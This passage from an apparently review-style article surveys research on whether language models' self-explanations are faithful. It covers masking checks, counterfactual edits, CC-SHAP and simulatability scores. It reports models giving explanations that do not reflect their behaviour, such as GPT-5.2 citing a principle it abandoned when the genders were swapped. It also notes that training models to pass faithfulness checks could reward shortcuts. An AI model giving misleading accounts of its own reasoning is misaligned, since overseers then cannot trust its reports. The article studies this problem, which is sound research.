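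Parcalabescu and Frank also ran a set of existing tests, though not those of Madsen and colleagues, on 11 models and five tasks. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations from the base version of Llama 2 7B counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacts to edits, so most tests of its step-by-step reasoning on e-SNLI gave it either 0% or 100%, depending on whether a changed or an unchanged answer counted as a sign of faithfulness. Some disagreement is to be expected because the tests differ in design and in the kind of explanation they examine, but they can't all be measuring the same thing.

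Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, gets closer to the model's workings. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer by hiding random groups of words and recording the effect, then does the same for the explanation. The score is high if the two sets of contributions are similar. The method requires the model's numerical scores for possible outputs and takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency. They add that even inspecting the parameters directly would not settle how similar the processes behind the answer and the explanation must be for the explanation to count as faithful.

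Madsen and colleagues mention this objection in one sentence and do not answer it. They could draw a reply from their own paper, where they often treat faithfulness as a matter of behaviour. In the abstract they ask whether explanations reflect the model's behaviour, although in the introduction they refer to its reasoning process. They also remark that a model good enough at imitating people would give explanations that are "self-consistent and thus faithful". Parcalabescu and Frank would reject that inference, since such a model could pass the checks without its explanations drawing on whatever produced its answers.

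There is some evidence that this happens. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to name the phrases that had most influenced their classifications. On film reviews, the models' choices matched those of human annotators to varying degrees, but did not correlate with any of three measures computed from the models' internal values. Masking the phrases that people chose also tended to change the models' answers. Randl and colleagues conclude that when self-explanations are faithful, it is because they mimic human judgement.

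How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know whether a different degree would have changed a hiring decision needs an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour. Someone who suspects the model is hiding its reasons needs more than that, and passing the checks cannot provide it.

The objection is much weaker when an explanation fails a check. If a model names the words it needs and then answers without them, its explanation is wrong, whatever happened inside the model. The advice not to trust self-explanations in general is based on failures, so it still holds. Madsen and colleagues consider passes more informative, but only as evidence of what a model is capable of, and a failure is stronger evidence about a single explanation.

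### Counterfactuals that change too much

Madsen and colleagues asked for as few edits as possible, but a sweeping rewrite can still pass the check, as Llama 2's version of the Ned Kelly review did. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measured how often models edit more than they need to in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025).

In ordinary text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would change a model's answer. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using three tasks whose inputs they could list in full. In the income task, a model judges from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and there are 1,920 possible inputs. The other tasks were to judge whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers had each model classify every input, so they could find the nearest input with a different answer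 and compare it with the model's counterfactual.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one prompt they asked for any edit that would change the answer, and in the other for the smallest such edit. An edit is valid if it changes the answer in a new session.

| | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income task (average of seven models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
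| Edits that were exactly the smallest sufficient one (all models and tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of o3's valid edits, house prices | 42% | 1% |

The overshoot is the extra distance beyond the smallest sufficient edit, as a share of the largest distance possible in the dataset. When o3 could make any edit, all its counterfactuals were valid, but many revealed little. Asked to change a house so it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit, most models changed too little to alter their answers. Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem with house prices across 20 rewordings of each prompt and three other distance measures.

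A faithfulness score for counterfactuals is therefore ambiguous, because sweeping rewrites can raise it and overly small edits can lower it. Madsen and colleagues' prompt resembles the request for the smallest edit, which may have caused the models to fail some checks, but the Ned Kelly rewrite shows that Llama 2 did not always follow the instruction.

Kalyvas and colleagues, who adapted the check for newer models, offer a partial reply. They measured how much of the original text each counterfactual preserved and found that most edits were local. Larger models, which passed more often, also tended to stay slightly closer to the original (a correlation of 0.32 between size and closeness), so their higher pass rate did not come from rewriting more. However, an edit can preserve most of the text and still be larger than necessary, as when a model changes ten words of a long review where changing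 one would have been enough.

Other studies find that the pass rate and the size of the edits vary widely. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. With a basic prompt, five of the seven produced valid counterfactuals for short film reviews more than 90% of the time, but the best model did so only 13% of the time on school mathematics problems. When the researchers asked the models to name the parts of a problem that led to their answer and then change only those, one Mistral model's validity in mathematics rose from 0% to more than 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%. In a problem about the weight of a box of sweets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds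 to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, two Mistral models had similar validity, 84% and 86%, but one changed about 14% of the text and the other 32%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tested models without starting a new session. When the earlier conversation stayed in the context, the validity of Gemma 2 27B's revised mathematics problems rose from 6% to 85%. This supports Madsen and colleagues' decision to use a new session, since most of those passes disappeared once the context no longer included the answer the model was supposed to give.

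Randl and colleagues also found that results depended on the task. Their two larger models changed their own answers in 94% and 95% of cases on film reviews, but in only 29% and 41% on food recall notices. When they failed, the models often found the right word but edited it in the wrong way. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", which belongs to the same class of hazard. The prompt had not named a target class, and the researchers think naming one would help. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes edited too much when deciding whether two records described the same thing. It changed every conflicting field at once, or changed both records.

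Randl and colleagues still recommend counterfactuals, as long as people check each one. This is sensible, because an average score doesn't show whether a particular counterfactual is valid. A user can find out by running it through the model again, and can also see how much has changed.

### Unstable models and artificial inputs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues raise a broader objection in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026. They argue that tests which edit the input and compare answers are unsuitable for language models.

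The same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so a single run proves little. Madsen and colleagues used single runs, though at a low temperature. Mayne and colleagues checked whether this instability explained the failures in their study of minimal edits. They reworded the income question 50 times and had Llama 3.3 70B classify the inputs again at a higher temperature. Of the counterfactuals that had failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. Instability matters for borderline cases, but it does not explain most of the failures in that study.

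Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. If so, an answer might change after masking for reasons unrelated to the words the model named. Madsen and colleagues tried six prompt versions on Llama 2 70B, but this only partly answers the objection, because the versions varied the instructions and not the formatting of the text. A useful control would be to mask the same number of random words and see how often the model answers "unknown".

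The third complaint is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. For example, it may still label a review as negative after all the words expressing an opinion have been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. That largely answers the complaint as it applies to Madsen and colleagues' checks, because a model that still answers without the words it named did not need them, even if they influenced its original answer.

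Finally, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by a model may contain patterns that the same model can exploit, and they cite Madsen and colleagues as an example of a study that uses such text. Their evidence is research showing that models prefer their own writing, which does not show that models exploit such patterns to pass these checks. But something similar did happen with one of Llama 2's counterfactuals about Mary, which passed the check while containing a leftover remark that gave away the requested answer. Like the objection about inner workings, this one casts doubt on passes more than on failures. The problem becomes more serious when developers train models to pass the checks, because training could reinforce any such shortcut.

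Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### How other researchers use the paper

Many researchers cite the paper as a warning. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) cites it and an earlier study for the suggestion that self-explanations "should not be trusted as accounts of model behavior". This is somewhat broader than the original finding, because Madsen and colleagues found that some explanations passed the checks reliably on some tasks, and they did not test the free-text explanations that Hong and Roth study.

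The 2025 study of minimal edits cites the paper as a source for the idea of self-generated counterfactuals. Others, including Kalyvas and colleagues and Doi and colleagues, use it as a method. *Did the Model Use That?*, an October 2026 study of training models to attribute their own answers, also cites the paper.

In the most ambitious adaptation, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues tried to extend the check to free-text explanations, which Madsen and colleagues had thought it could not test. Dhaini and colleagues minimally edit the explanation so that it supports a different answer, then give the model the original question and the edited explanation in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the original explanation as faithful.

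This test differs from the original because the question stays the same and the model gets a misleading argument about it. A model that follows any argument in its prompt would pass every time. Passing shows that an explanation can steer the model, but this is weak evidence that the explanation reflects what led to the first answer. Moreover, in the main experiments the models explained the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, not their own answers.

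Dhaini and colleagues compared the adapted check with another faithfulness measure, and the two disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the researchers counted the top quarter of scores on the other measure as faithful, regardless of how high or low those scores were. They also used the explanations as worked examples in prompts. Choosing the explanations that did worst on the adapted check lowered average accuracy by 4.1 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The whole decline came from mathematics problems, and on the other five tasks the worst-scoring explanations led to accuracy nearly 3 points higher on average than random ones. The researchers advise against treating any single measure as the truth about faithfulness.

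### Explanations that help people predict a model

An explanation can fail a strict check and still be informative. For example, it may help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, and how much it helps is called simulatability. Madsen and colleagues discuss simulatability briefly but prefer faithfulness, because observers may predict correctly from their own knowledge of the world rather than from the explanation.

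Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, address much of this problem by having observers predict a model's answer twice, with and without the explanation. Mayne also led the study of minimal edits, but this paper's results are more favourable. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of related questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features.

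If *a* is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in observers' predictions that comes from seeing the explanation. Suppose observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it. They gain 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made their predictions less accurate.

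All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Randomness in the models' answers limits how high the score can go, but not enough to explain the shortfall. For Qwen3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

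Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. This is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, although some models may have drawn on their written reasoning. An outside model could also supply roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Self-explanations seem to be useful largely because they are sensible accounts of why someone would give that answer, which fits Madsen and colleagues' remark about imitating people.

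Hong and Roth also found that explanations helped both human participants and language-model judges on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 16.

These results are compatible with those of Madsen and colleagues because the two methods use different standards. When Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" as the words it needed to judge the Ned Kelly review, it failed the self-consistency check because it could still classify the review without them. An observer who read that list might still correctly predict how Llama 2 would respond to other reviews containing those words. Such partial information can improve an explanation's simulatability score, but an explanation passes the self-consistency check only if one definite claim is true.

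The studies also used different tasks, and models about two years apart, so part of the contrast may reflect progress. Mayne and colleagues cite Madsen and colleagues among researchers who have asked whether models know how they make decisions, but do not dispute their results. Both groups found large differences between tasks. The average simulatability score was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and the explanations did not help for some combinations of model and dataset.
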